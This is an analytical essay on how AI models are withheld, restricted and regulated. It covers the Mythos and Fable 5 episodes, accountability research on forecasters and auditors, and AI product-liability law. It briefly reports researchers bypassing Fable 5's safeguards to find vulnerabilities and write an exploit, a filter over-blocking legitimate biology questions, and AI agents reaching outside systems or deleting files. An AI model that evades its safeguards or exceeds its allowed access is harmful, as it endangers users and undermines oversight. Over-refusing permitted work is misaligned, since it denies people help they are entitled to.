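Because the block affected one country for a month, researchers could estimate its effects by comparing Italian software developers with developers elsewhere. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that developers who belonged to an organisation were about 50% less likely to publish a software release in the first two working days of the block, but soon recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect on experienced developers' total output and only small losses on routine work such as debugging. It also found tentative signs that Italians used virtual private networks to get around the block. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated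 that developers' productivity fell by 6.4% during the block.

Programmers were probably harmed, but only modestly. These figures don't cover students, translators or anyone else who used ChatGPT, and nobody has put a comparable value on the privacy improvements, which OpenAI applied across Europe.

No court has decided whether the Garante was right about the law, either. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled a €15 million fine that the Garante had later imposed on OpenAI. PPC Land reports that the court found Italy had no jurisdiction over the company and did not clear OpenAI of the violations.

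### Mythos and the June 2026 order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company withheld it from the public and offered it to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company's safety framework did not require this. As with GPT-2, the decision was a judgement outside the rules, but The Decoder notes that this time thousands of vulnerabilities provided real evidence of danger.

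Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that Mythos was less special than it seemed, because small, cheap public models could reproduce much of its analysis of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If so, withholding Mythos prevented less harm than Anthropic claimed. But Fort's company, Aisle, sells security tools, and Aisle's test began with flaws that Mythos had already found. Recognising a known flaw is much easier than finding a new one in millions of lines of code.

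*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, raises a different objection, that a private company was deciding by itself which critical systems to defend first, at the expense of people "who never had a say". The government, however, opposed a plan to give 120 more companies access to the model, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The reported reason was a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic denied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Refusing access for that reason could leave defenders waiting, even though the refusal would not be based on a finding about safety.

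Nobody can tell whether Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos, because nobody knows what criminals would have done with it. The public didn't have to wait long for something similar. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which had the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards.

Three days later the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*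 gives the argument for the order, that when a bypass might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical questions later.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by then the company had found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, the bypass added almost no harm, yet the order kept a useful model from the public for almost three weeks. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a refusal was mistaken, but it comes from the company that the order hurt, and officials did not have the results on 12 June. They could have first asked for a comparison with older models, which shouldn't take long once someone has the prompts.

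### Blocking requests instead of models

A developer can also release a model but block some requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives a reason that closely follows the break-even rule. The company knew the block would frustrate legitimate users, but misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a better filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

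In August, after consulting experts and retraining the filter, Anthropic cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Most of the questions it had been diverting were therefore ones it now considers acceptable, such as requests to explain lab results. A developer can discover this kind of mistake because it sees the requests it refuses. The weaker model also still answers diverted requests, so each mistake does less harm than withholding the whole system would. Professional biologists are affected more than other users, since questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

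### How far should precaution go?

A government can reverse a refusal in weeks, as it did with Fable 5, but it can't reverse mass deaths. The people who would die have usually not agreed to the risk and would get little of the profit. If the harm would be a million times greater than the benefit, the break-even risk is about one in a million, which is far too low for a developer to confirm by testing. People who favour precaution conclude that developers should have to wait when nobody can estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

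Applying that argument literally would block almost every capable model, because nobody can prove that the risk is so small. The argument also leaves out catastrophes that a refusal might allow. A hospital that can't use Mythos may leave a security flaw unfixed that attackers find by other means, and a biologist without a good model may take longer to develop a vaccine during an epidemic. Blocking one company's model also achieves little if a rival releases a similar one a month later.

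Precaution is easiest to justify as a pause, when the harm would be permanent and there is a realistic plan to learn more. Whoever imposes the pause should specify what evidence would end it and set a date to review it. The Garante gave OpenAI a list of measures and a deadline, while officials announced no test that Fable 5 could pass to return to the market. A review date would be useful even if developers could appeal, because a developer may decide that fighting its regulator isn't worth the trouble, and the people who would have benefited may never know there was a decision to appeal.

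## Do people decide better when judged by process or by results?

The people who decide whether an AI system is safe usually have to answer to someone, such as an employer, a client or a regulator. That person or organization can judge them by how they reached a decision (process accountability) or by what happened afterwards (outcome accountability). The choice matters even if nothing goes wrong, because people decide differently when they know how they will be judged.

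### The case for each

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) compares judging people by process with judging them by results for American intelligence agencies, whose analysts also have to forecast from incomplete evidence. The main argument for process accountability is that analysts can't control events. If an agency punishes them for bad luck, they may copy their colleagues' predictions, reasoning that the agency can't fire everyone. They may also defend a failing forecast for too long.

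People can manipulate results, too. Division managers at the food company Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services, at a cost to the company as a whole. Similarly, an AI auditor whose reputation depended on how few of its approved systems caused harm could improve its record by taking only easy cases.

Supporters of outcome accountability reply that it leaves people free to try methods outside the rulebook and gives them less reason to spend time looking rigorous. An analyst who rejects the consensus may seem careless to colleagues, but will get credit if the consensus turns out to be wrong.

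Whether people prefer to judge others by process or by results depends partly on whom they trust. Tetlock and Mellers observe that critics of big companies tend to demand numerical targets for the treatment of minorities, because they doubt that the companies' internal procedures mean much. Critics of public schools demand test results for much the same reason. People who distrust AI developers would probably care more about results than about safety frameworks, while people who trust them would probably care more about the frameworks.

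Judging people by process or by results doesn't necessarily make them better at telling safe systems from dangerous ones. Suppose an assessor reviews 100 harmful and 100 harmless AI systems, and blocks 80 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones. If the assessor's superiors start punishing every accident, the assessor might block 95 of the harmful systems but also about 50 of the harmless ones. The assessor would mistakenly approve fewer systems and mistakenly refuse many more, without having become more skilled. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the assessor needs better evidence or a better way of using it.

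### What the laboratory experiments found

Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that it made people's probability judgements better calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, point out that calibration improved in one of the experiments and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones in another, while overall accuracy did not change. People under process accountability also used irrelevant information more often.

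The benefit of process accountability also depends on the task. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people judged cases from several clues. In the simpler tasks, where each clue added a fixed amount to the answer, people judged better under process accountability than under outcome accountability. This advantage disappeared in more complex tasks, where the effect of one clue depended on another. To explain this, the researchers propose that process accountability helps people work out how much each clue counts, but does not help them recognise a case that resembles one they remember.

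AI risks often seem closer to the complex kind. A model that knows a lot of virology may be fairly harmless, and so may an agent that can order supplies online, but a system with both abilities could be dangerous. An assessor who scores each ability separately and adds up the scores would have a clear justification but could still miss the danger.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether having to justify judgements improves them. In two experiments, with 144 and 110 people, participants estimated how poisonous pictured bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from features such as leg length. Some participants had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgements well enough for another person to reproduce them. In the final test of the complex task, their average error was 6.2, compared with 5.5 for people who explained nothing. In the simple task, the figures were 6.2 and 5.8. The statistical analysis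 did not support the idea that explaining improved accuracy. Explaining only made people slightly less confident in the judgements they had just explained.

Process accountability may have looked good in earlier studies because outcome accountability made the comparison group's judgements worse. But Hoffmann and colleagues paid all their participants for accuracy, so even those who didn't explain their judgements were partly accountable for results. Explaining 20 judgements may also have been too little to change anyone's habits.

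*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) identifies two other weaknesses in the laboratory evidence. Participants under process accountability usually didn't know what the experimenters considered a good process, so they had to think hard about how to defend themselves, whereas an employee with an official checklist can simply follow it. The experimenters also tended to treat the process groups with more respect. They often promised these groups an interview about their reasoning, but offered some outcome groups only a bonus for accuracy. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore have come from the more respectful treatment.

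### Ten months of forecasting

A much longer experiment took place inside a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing research teams, recruited 1,850 people to forecast world events from August 2014 to June 2015. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June, and could revise each forecast until the question closed. Everyone in the main comparison first took a 90-minute course on good forecasting, which covered techniques such as looking up how often similar events had happened before.

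The team then randomly assigned people to be judged on their process, their results or an equal mix of both. Half of the process score, which ran from 0 to 100, came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years: how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their explanations, news stories they opened and longer comments they wrote. Participants knew roughly how this half worked but not which habits counted. For the other half, about 11 trained forecasters rated a typical explanation on its usefulness and how well it applied what the course taught.

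Results were scored with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs was off by 0.25 on "yes" and by 0.25 on "no", and so scores 0.0625 twice, or 0.125. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% on a yes-or-no question always earns 0.5. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages:

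| People answered for | Pooled error score (lower is better) | Explanations that led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| An equal mix | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |

On a yes-or-no question, a person who gives the right answer a 63% chance scores 0.28, and one who gives it about a 59% chance scores 0.33. The difference is modest, and it was even smaller between individual forecasters. Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. Individuals with mixed accountability did about as well as those who answered only for results.

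In every group, people who said they used the course's guidelines more were more accurate. The process group had the strongest incentive to use them but still did worst. Once people earn points for a habit, it may stop being a useful sign of good forecasting. The researchers suggest that people judged by process stick too closely to standard practice, while people judged by results experiment and learn what works.

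Process accountability made people better at persuading others. Readers changed their forecasts more often after reading the process group's explanations, and 85% of all changes were improvements. The typical improvement was the same size whichever group had written the explanation. This persuasiveness is an advantage for AI safety, where a developer's reasoning has to be clear enough for outsiders to check, but it could also make a mistaken determination more convincing.

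The researchers caution that they tested only one version of each kind of accountability and that better guidelines might have helped the process group. They also note that the setting was unusually good for learning from results, because it had more than 130 questions with clear answers and a typical forecaster had about three settled each month. A separate group that was not held accountable scored 0.41, but it had no training and was poorly matched with the others, so its score gives only a rough idea of what accountability adds.

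### Sticking to the rules or straying from them

The two kinds of accountability also lead to different mistakes. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) asked people to make predictions from several unreliable clues. People judged by process tended to follow the rules too closely, while those judged by results tended to depart from them too much. Group norms focused on oneself reduced the excessive conformity, and norms focused on others reduced the excessive deviation.

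OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users looks rather like excessive conformity, since the company trusted good test scores over its testers' unease. The rating agency made the opposite error when it enlarged triple-A layers beyond what its own model supported, although it had a commercial motive that the laboratory participants lacked. Requiring assessors always to trust the scores, or always to trust their instincts, would prevent one of these errors and encourage the other.

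Auditing is the most familiar form of process accountability, and the accounting scholar Michael Power thought it tended to become ritual. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he examined how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors often could not judge the work itself, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for controlling it. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. An audit could then reassure people without establishing that patients or students were better off, and when something went wrong, people usually demanded more audits.

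TÜV Rheinland's visits to the PIP implant factory fit this description well, since its auditors examined the quality system and never tested an implant. Even if Power is right, such audits may still help, because a company that expects an auditor may fix real problems before the visit. Records of food and chemical safety give some idea of how often that happens.

### Three ways to write a safety rule

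Governments face a similar choice when they regulate companies. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by whether they apply to a company's planning, its actions or its results:

| Type of rule | What the company must do | When it works best | A possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Take prescribed steps | Companies are alike and their technology changes slowly | Run a named set of cyberattack tests before release |
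| Performance-based | Achieve a set result | The government can measure results cheaply | Miss no more than 5% of cancers on a standard set of scans |
| Management-based | Find its own risks, plan for them and keep records | Neither condition holds | Write and follow a safety framework |

Governments use management rules for chemical plants because the plants differ too much for one list of equipment to suit them all, and explosions are too rare for regulators to judge a plant by counting them. After an accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators began to require companies to analyse what could go wrong in their own plants and prepare for it. Food companies similarly have to identify the points in production where they can control a hazard such as bacteria, set a limit at each point and record whether they stay within it.

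The food rules produced a lot of bad paperwork. In 2000 and 2001, the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, nearly all of which had incomplete hazard analyses. The FDA visited fish processors only once a year, and in about half of the inspections the production line it had chosen wasn't running, so inspectors could only read the records.

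Yet food seems to have become safer. After the rules took effect, salmonella in meat and poultry fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illness from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these comparisons don't rule out other causes. The meat rules also limited salmonella itself, so any improvement they caused came from a mixture of planning and measured results. Still, the figures are some evidence that companies can benefit from examining their own risks, even when they do it badly.

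Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum have since applied the idea to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They argue that fixed rules suit AI poorly because it has so many uses and changes so fast. For example, a ban on using race as a variable may not stop a model from discriminating by postcode. They think a standard performance test still makes sense for a narrow product such as an AI braking system, but much less for a general model with thousands of uses. They would instead require companies to continually look for risks and keep people responsible for controlling them, much as a dog owner keeps hold of a leash.

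Most Western rules already work this way, according to *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Coglianese and Crum place the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in this category, and California's safety frameworks belong there too. But companies can produce the required plans without taking them seriously, so Coglianese and Crum want regulators or outside auditors to check them. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* is more pessimistic, warning that AI risk management is on course to produce ever more technical practices that suit large companies and their experts without reducing harm enough.

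The forecasting experiment gives this worry some support, because it suggests companies judged by their plans may get better at explaining than at being right. But the comparison is loose, because the experiment tested individuals and because a management rule leaves a company freer to choose its own methods than a checklist would.

### Where results can do the judging

Judging people by results works best when results arrive often, when investigators can trace them to a decision, and when whoever made the decision can pay for the harm. Many ordinary AI errors meet these conditions. Suppose the maker of a scan-reading tool says it misses 5% of cancers, and in one year the tool reads the scans of 1,000 people who turn out to have cancer. If the claim is true, the tool should miss about 50. If it misses 100, bad luck can't plausibly explain the difference, and the maker can probably afford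 to compensate the patients. A regulator then has little reason to spend months studying the maker's internal procedures.

Catastrophes don't reliably meet any of the conditions. Suppose careful developers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and careless ones a 1-in-100 chance. After ten years, about 99% of the careful developers would have a clean record, but so would about 90% of the careless ones. A bonus for a clean record would therefore reward nearly all the careless developers. If a catastrophe did happen, the damage could exceed everything the company owned, and investigators might struggle to establish which company's model an attacker had used.

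Many harms fall between these extremes. When an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the cause might be the model, the software around it or the customer's own instructions. Better logs would make the cause easier to trace, which would make it more practical to judge people by results. But even perfect logs would cover only systems in use, so they would not show when a system had been wrongly kept out of use.

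### Scoring assessors on their forecasts

One compromise is to require assessors to publish forecasts that others can check within months, and to score those forecasts for accuracy. An auditor might estimate the chance that outside researchers will bypass a model's main safeguards within 90 days, or that the developer will have to withdraw an update within a month. Such events happen often enough for assessors to learn from them, and the forecasts involve the same safeguards and judgements that matter in a catastrophe.

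The Brier score suits this purpose because people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose researchers bypass 30% of models within 90 days. An auditor who always says 30% will average 0.42, while one who reassures clients by saying 5% will average a worse score of about 0.55. After enough forecasts, the difference will be hard to attribute to luck.

The score is almost useless for rare events. If an event has a 1% chance, an auditor who correctly forecasts 1% will average 0.0198, and one who always forecasts zero will average 0.0200. Telling them apart would take an enormous number of forecasts, so the questions have to be about fairly common events.

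Tetlock and Mellers proposed repeated competitions between methods of intelligence analysis and discussed several objections to scoring accuracy that also apply to AI. A forecast can prevent the event it predicts. If an auditor warns that a filter will fail and the developer repairs it, the warning will look wrong. The auditor could instead forecast whether the existing filter will fail a test that another team is about to run. Forecasts about what would happen after release can't be scored if the developer never releases the model, which is another reason to include questions about tests.

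Some assessors might exaggerate a risk on purpose, because missing a real danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm. It would be better to forecast the risk honestly and make the decision more cautious by setting a lower break-even risk.

Assessors could also raise their scores by choosing easy questions, so someone else should write the questions. All assessors should answer the same ones, because otherwise an assessor who examines only simple chatbots would look better than one who examines the most capable models.

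The most serious doubt is whether skill at forecasting common events carries over to rare ones. Tetlock and Mellers report that people who forecast well in one area of politics are only slightly more likely to do so in another. A good record of predicting whether safeguards will be bypassed would therefore be weak evidence that an auditor can judge the risk of a pandemic. A bad record would be more useful, because an auditor that kept misjudging safeguards that researchers broke within weeks would give us little reason to trust its opinion on catastrophes.

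Regulators would still need to examine an assessor's reasoning, especially about catastrophes, and could combine that review with the forecast scores. The forecasting tournament offers some support for this combination, since people judged on both process and results were nearly as accurate as those judged only on results, and explained themselves nearly as well as those judged only on process. Published scores could help an honest auditor win work without pleasing every client. But a developer might prefer a lenient auditor with a poor score, so the scores would matter only if regulators, insurers or customers took them into account.

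## Should following the process protect a company from liability?

Courts also have to choose between judging by process and judging by results. When someone sues over an injury from an approved product, the maker often replies that it did everything the regulator required. If a court accepts that as a complete defense, the injured person gets no compensation from the maker, even if the approval was a mistake.

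### Fault, defect and compliance

To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the injury. Judge Learned Hand gave a rough formula for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a runaway barge: a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the size of the harm times its probability. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Product liability usually falls between the two, because the injured person must prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless. Many American courts call a design defective only if the maker could reasonably have made it safer.

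A compliance defence protects a company from some or all liability because it followed the required process. It can give the company complete immunity, or it can create a presumption that the company took reasonable care, which the injured person can try to rebut. In its weakest form, the jury hears that the company followed the rules and decides how much that matters.

American courts usually apply the weakest form of protection. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, treats a product that breaks a safety regulation as defective with regard to the risks the regulation was meant to reduce. Meeting the regulation counts in the maker's favour but doesn't settle the case. Regulations often set only a minimum, and the maker may know about a danger that the regulator doesn't.

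In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast, at a time when few tug owners had fitted them. Similarly, an AI developer that ran the same tests as its rivals would have some evidence of care, but not a full defence.

A few states have given companies more protection. Texas presumes that a maker isn't liable for a design that met mandatory federal safety standards, unless the standards were inadequate or the maker withheld information. Michigan went furthest in 1995, when it barred almost all lawsuits over drugs that the FDA had approved. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most American claims over Vioxx, but most Michigan patients had no claim because of the state's law. Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023.

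### A catheter and an injection

Federal law can also override state lawsuits altogether. The US Supreme Court reached opposite results on this in two cases only a year apart.

In 1996 a doctor opening Charles Riegel's blocked artery inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond the pressure on its label. The balloon burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued, arguing that Medtronic had designed and labelled the catheter badly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1. A 1976 law bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The FDA had approved the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding route for devices, and a jury verdict that the catheter should have been safer would have amounted to an extra state requirement.

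The *Riegel* ruling still allows people to sue a maker for breaking FDA rules. It also doesn't protect the makers of most AI medical devices, which reach the market through the 510(k) route. In 1996 the court let a patient sue over a 510(k) pacemaker because the FDA had found only that it was equivalent to an older device. According to the *Riegel* opinion, the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval review and 20 on a 510(k) review.

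Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine in 2000 and received an injection of Phenergan, Wyeth's drug for nausea. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The FDA had approved a label that warned of this danger but didn't tell doctors to avoid the injection method the clinic used. A jury awarded her about $7 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3 in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

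The two results differ mainly because Congress had restricted state requirements for devices but never passed an equivalent rule for prescription drugs. Wyeth could also have obeyed both the FDA and the jury, because FDA rules let a drug company strengthen a warning first and get approval afterwards. Medtronic needed permission before changing the catheter's design. A drug company can still escape a claim that its warning was too weak if there is "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected a stronger one.

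The FDA reviews a new drug at least as thoroughly as a catheter, so the quality of its review doesn't explain the difference. The distinction can produce strange results. In 2011 the court protected the makers of generic drugs from similar lawsuits, because they must copy the brand-name label and can't strengthen its warnings themselves. Levine would probably have lost if the clinic had used a generic version of the same drug.

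If Congress requires approval for AI models, it should specify how approval affects lawsuits. Under the reasoning in *Wyeth*, most developers would have a weak claim to protection because they can add a safeguard or withdraw a model without anyone's permission.

### Europe's one-sided presumption

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The main exception is free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Injured people must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

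Breaking the rules counts heavily against a maker. Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient an overdose. If she shows that the pump didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent overdoses, the court presumes that the pump was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. If the pump met every requirement, the court takes that into account but doesn't presume that the pump was safe.

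Breaking a minimum standard is usually stronger evidence of a defect than meeting one is of safety. Suppose 95% of safe products and 60% of defective products comply with the rules. A breach is then eight times as common among defective products (40% against 5%), while compliance is only about 1.6 times as common among safe ones. This difference supports presuming a defect after a breach, even though the presumption may look unfair to makers.

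Courts also presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence or if the product obviously malfunctions in normal use. When a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect is likely. That should help people injured by AI systems, since they can rarely examine how a system reached its answer.

The directive still gives makers some defences. A maker isn't liable if the law required the feature that made the product defective, but this defence doesn't apply if the law merely allowed the feature. A maker can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is the closest the directive comes to protecting a company that honestly but mistakenly approved a product, although it depends on what anyone could have known, not on what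 the company knew, and member states may exclude it. A software maker remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates, or by its failure to provide a necessary safety update, while the product is under its control.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, and a business can't use it to claim for its own losses. If an AI agent deletes a company's records, the company therefore has to rely on its contract or on national law.

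The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Several members of the European Parliament want to reopen the question after AI agents reached outside organisations' systems during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments go wrong. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from agents. But the Act's fines don't compensate victims,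 and the Product Liability Directive may not cover a model still in testing, because its developer hasn't yet placed it on the market.

### American offers of protection

California considered several forms of the compliance defence in one bill, SB 813. The March 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system if a private body chosen by the Attorney General had certified the system, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the approach but warned against deciding too early who should certify that companies are making a genuine effort.

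Lawmakers then weakened the immunity to a presumption of reasonable care, which applied if the system was certified when the injury happened, and later removed that too. The official summary of the final version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), contains no protection from lawsuits. The governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). By January 2028 a state agency must take steps to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. California will therefore have officially recognised assessors whose approval doesn't block a lawsuit, though a developer could still offer it to a jury as evidence of care.

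Other measures would give companies more:

| Measure | What the company must do | What it gains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish safety and transparency reports, and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly | Immunity for disasters such as mass deaths | A bill that OpenAI supported in 2026; Illinois enacted a different one, SB 315 |
| Federal RISE Act | Publish a model's specifications and keep them up to date | Immunity for many errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use the model for clients | Introduced in June 2025, not enacted |
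| Texas AI law | Find the violation itself, for example through testing or an internal review under a recognised risk framework | A defence against the state's penalties, but not against injury lawsuits | In force since January 2026 |

The Illinois bill is the worst deal for the public. A developer would qualify for protection by publishing reports, even if they described poor tests, and the protection would apply to the disasters for which victims most need compensation. The Texas defence is easier to justify because it rewards a company for finding its own mistakes and takes nothing from anyone who was injured.

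In March 2026 the White House proposed liability protections that developers would not have to qualify for. Its legislative framework recommended that states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully (Tran, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, 2026). It also urged Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and to override state laws on developers' liability (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*, 2026).

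By the autumn, after several incidents with AI agents, senior officials were praising lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But existing law may be inadequate for holding them liable. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. Courts also have few precedents for dividing responsibility between the company that built a model and the customer that used it (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

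Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is close to a negligence rule. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft as making it easier for third parties to sue. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft from September combines a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. None of these proposals has become law.

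### Leniency for companies that report

The administration has also considered protecting companies that reveal their mistakes. On 9 October 2026, the White House's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. But at a closed meeting on 12 November, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, according to an unnamed official cited in the Chinese financial site 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The officials reportedly argued that the old thresholds for regulatory action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

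A spokesperson gave a more cautious account of the same meeting. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), relaying Reuters, says that members discussed how operators of banks, energy systems and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. They were considering options and had not adopted any new protection.

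A firmer plan emerged on 7 December. The Korean article *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the administration intended to issue a presidential memorandum telling agencies to review how they could limit liability for people and companies that voluntarily report security flaws or incidents. Agencies would have 12 months to act, and companies would remain responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. A 2015 law already protects companies that share information about cyber threats in specified ways, but it was due to expire on 11 December. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a coalition of 35 industry groups had asked Congress to extend it.

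Protecting companies for reporting mistakes is easier to defend than protecting them for compliance, because the public gets information in return. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally waives its penalties if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing. Agencies could offer AI companies the same arrangement without taking anything from victims if they limit only their own penalties.

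### The case for a shield

Companies want to know in advance what the law requires of them, but a developer that follows a detailed federal test plan can still lose a negligence case in one state and win an identical case in another. Juries are also prone to outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known at the time. And it seems unfair to tell a company exactly what to do and then punish it for doing that.

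Juries may also overlook the people a product helped. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in *Riegel* that a jury sees the harm done by a riskier design but not its benefits, because "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court". A regulator can at least try to consider both the people harmed and the people helped. Enough lawsuits can force a good product off the market, which has the same effect as a regulator mistakenly refusing to approve it.

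Something like this happened to childhood vaccines. Parents filed nine lawsuits against makers of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American makers stopped selling it. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

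Liability can also discourage suppliers from selling to a company. Around 1990, patients with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied some of the material, after the implant maker went bankrupt. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that the increased risk of lawsuits led to a large fall in patents for medical implants. A company that supplies a general-purpose model to hospitals is in a similar position to DuPont, though it usually has far more influence over how its product behaves.

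### What a shield does to care

The main objection is that a protected company has little reason to do more than the rules require. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A required test costs $1 million and reduces the chance to 5%. The developer knows of another test that costs $2 million and would reduce the chance further, to 2%. The second test is worth running because it prevents $3 million of expected harm.

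| Legal rule | Tests the developer runs | Developer's expected cost | Expected harm that victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete compliance defence | Required test only | $1 million | $5 million |
| Negligence, applied perfectly | Both | $3 million | $2 million |
| Strict liability | Both | $5 million | Nothing |

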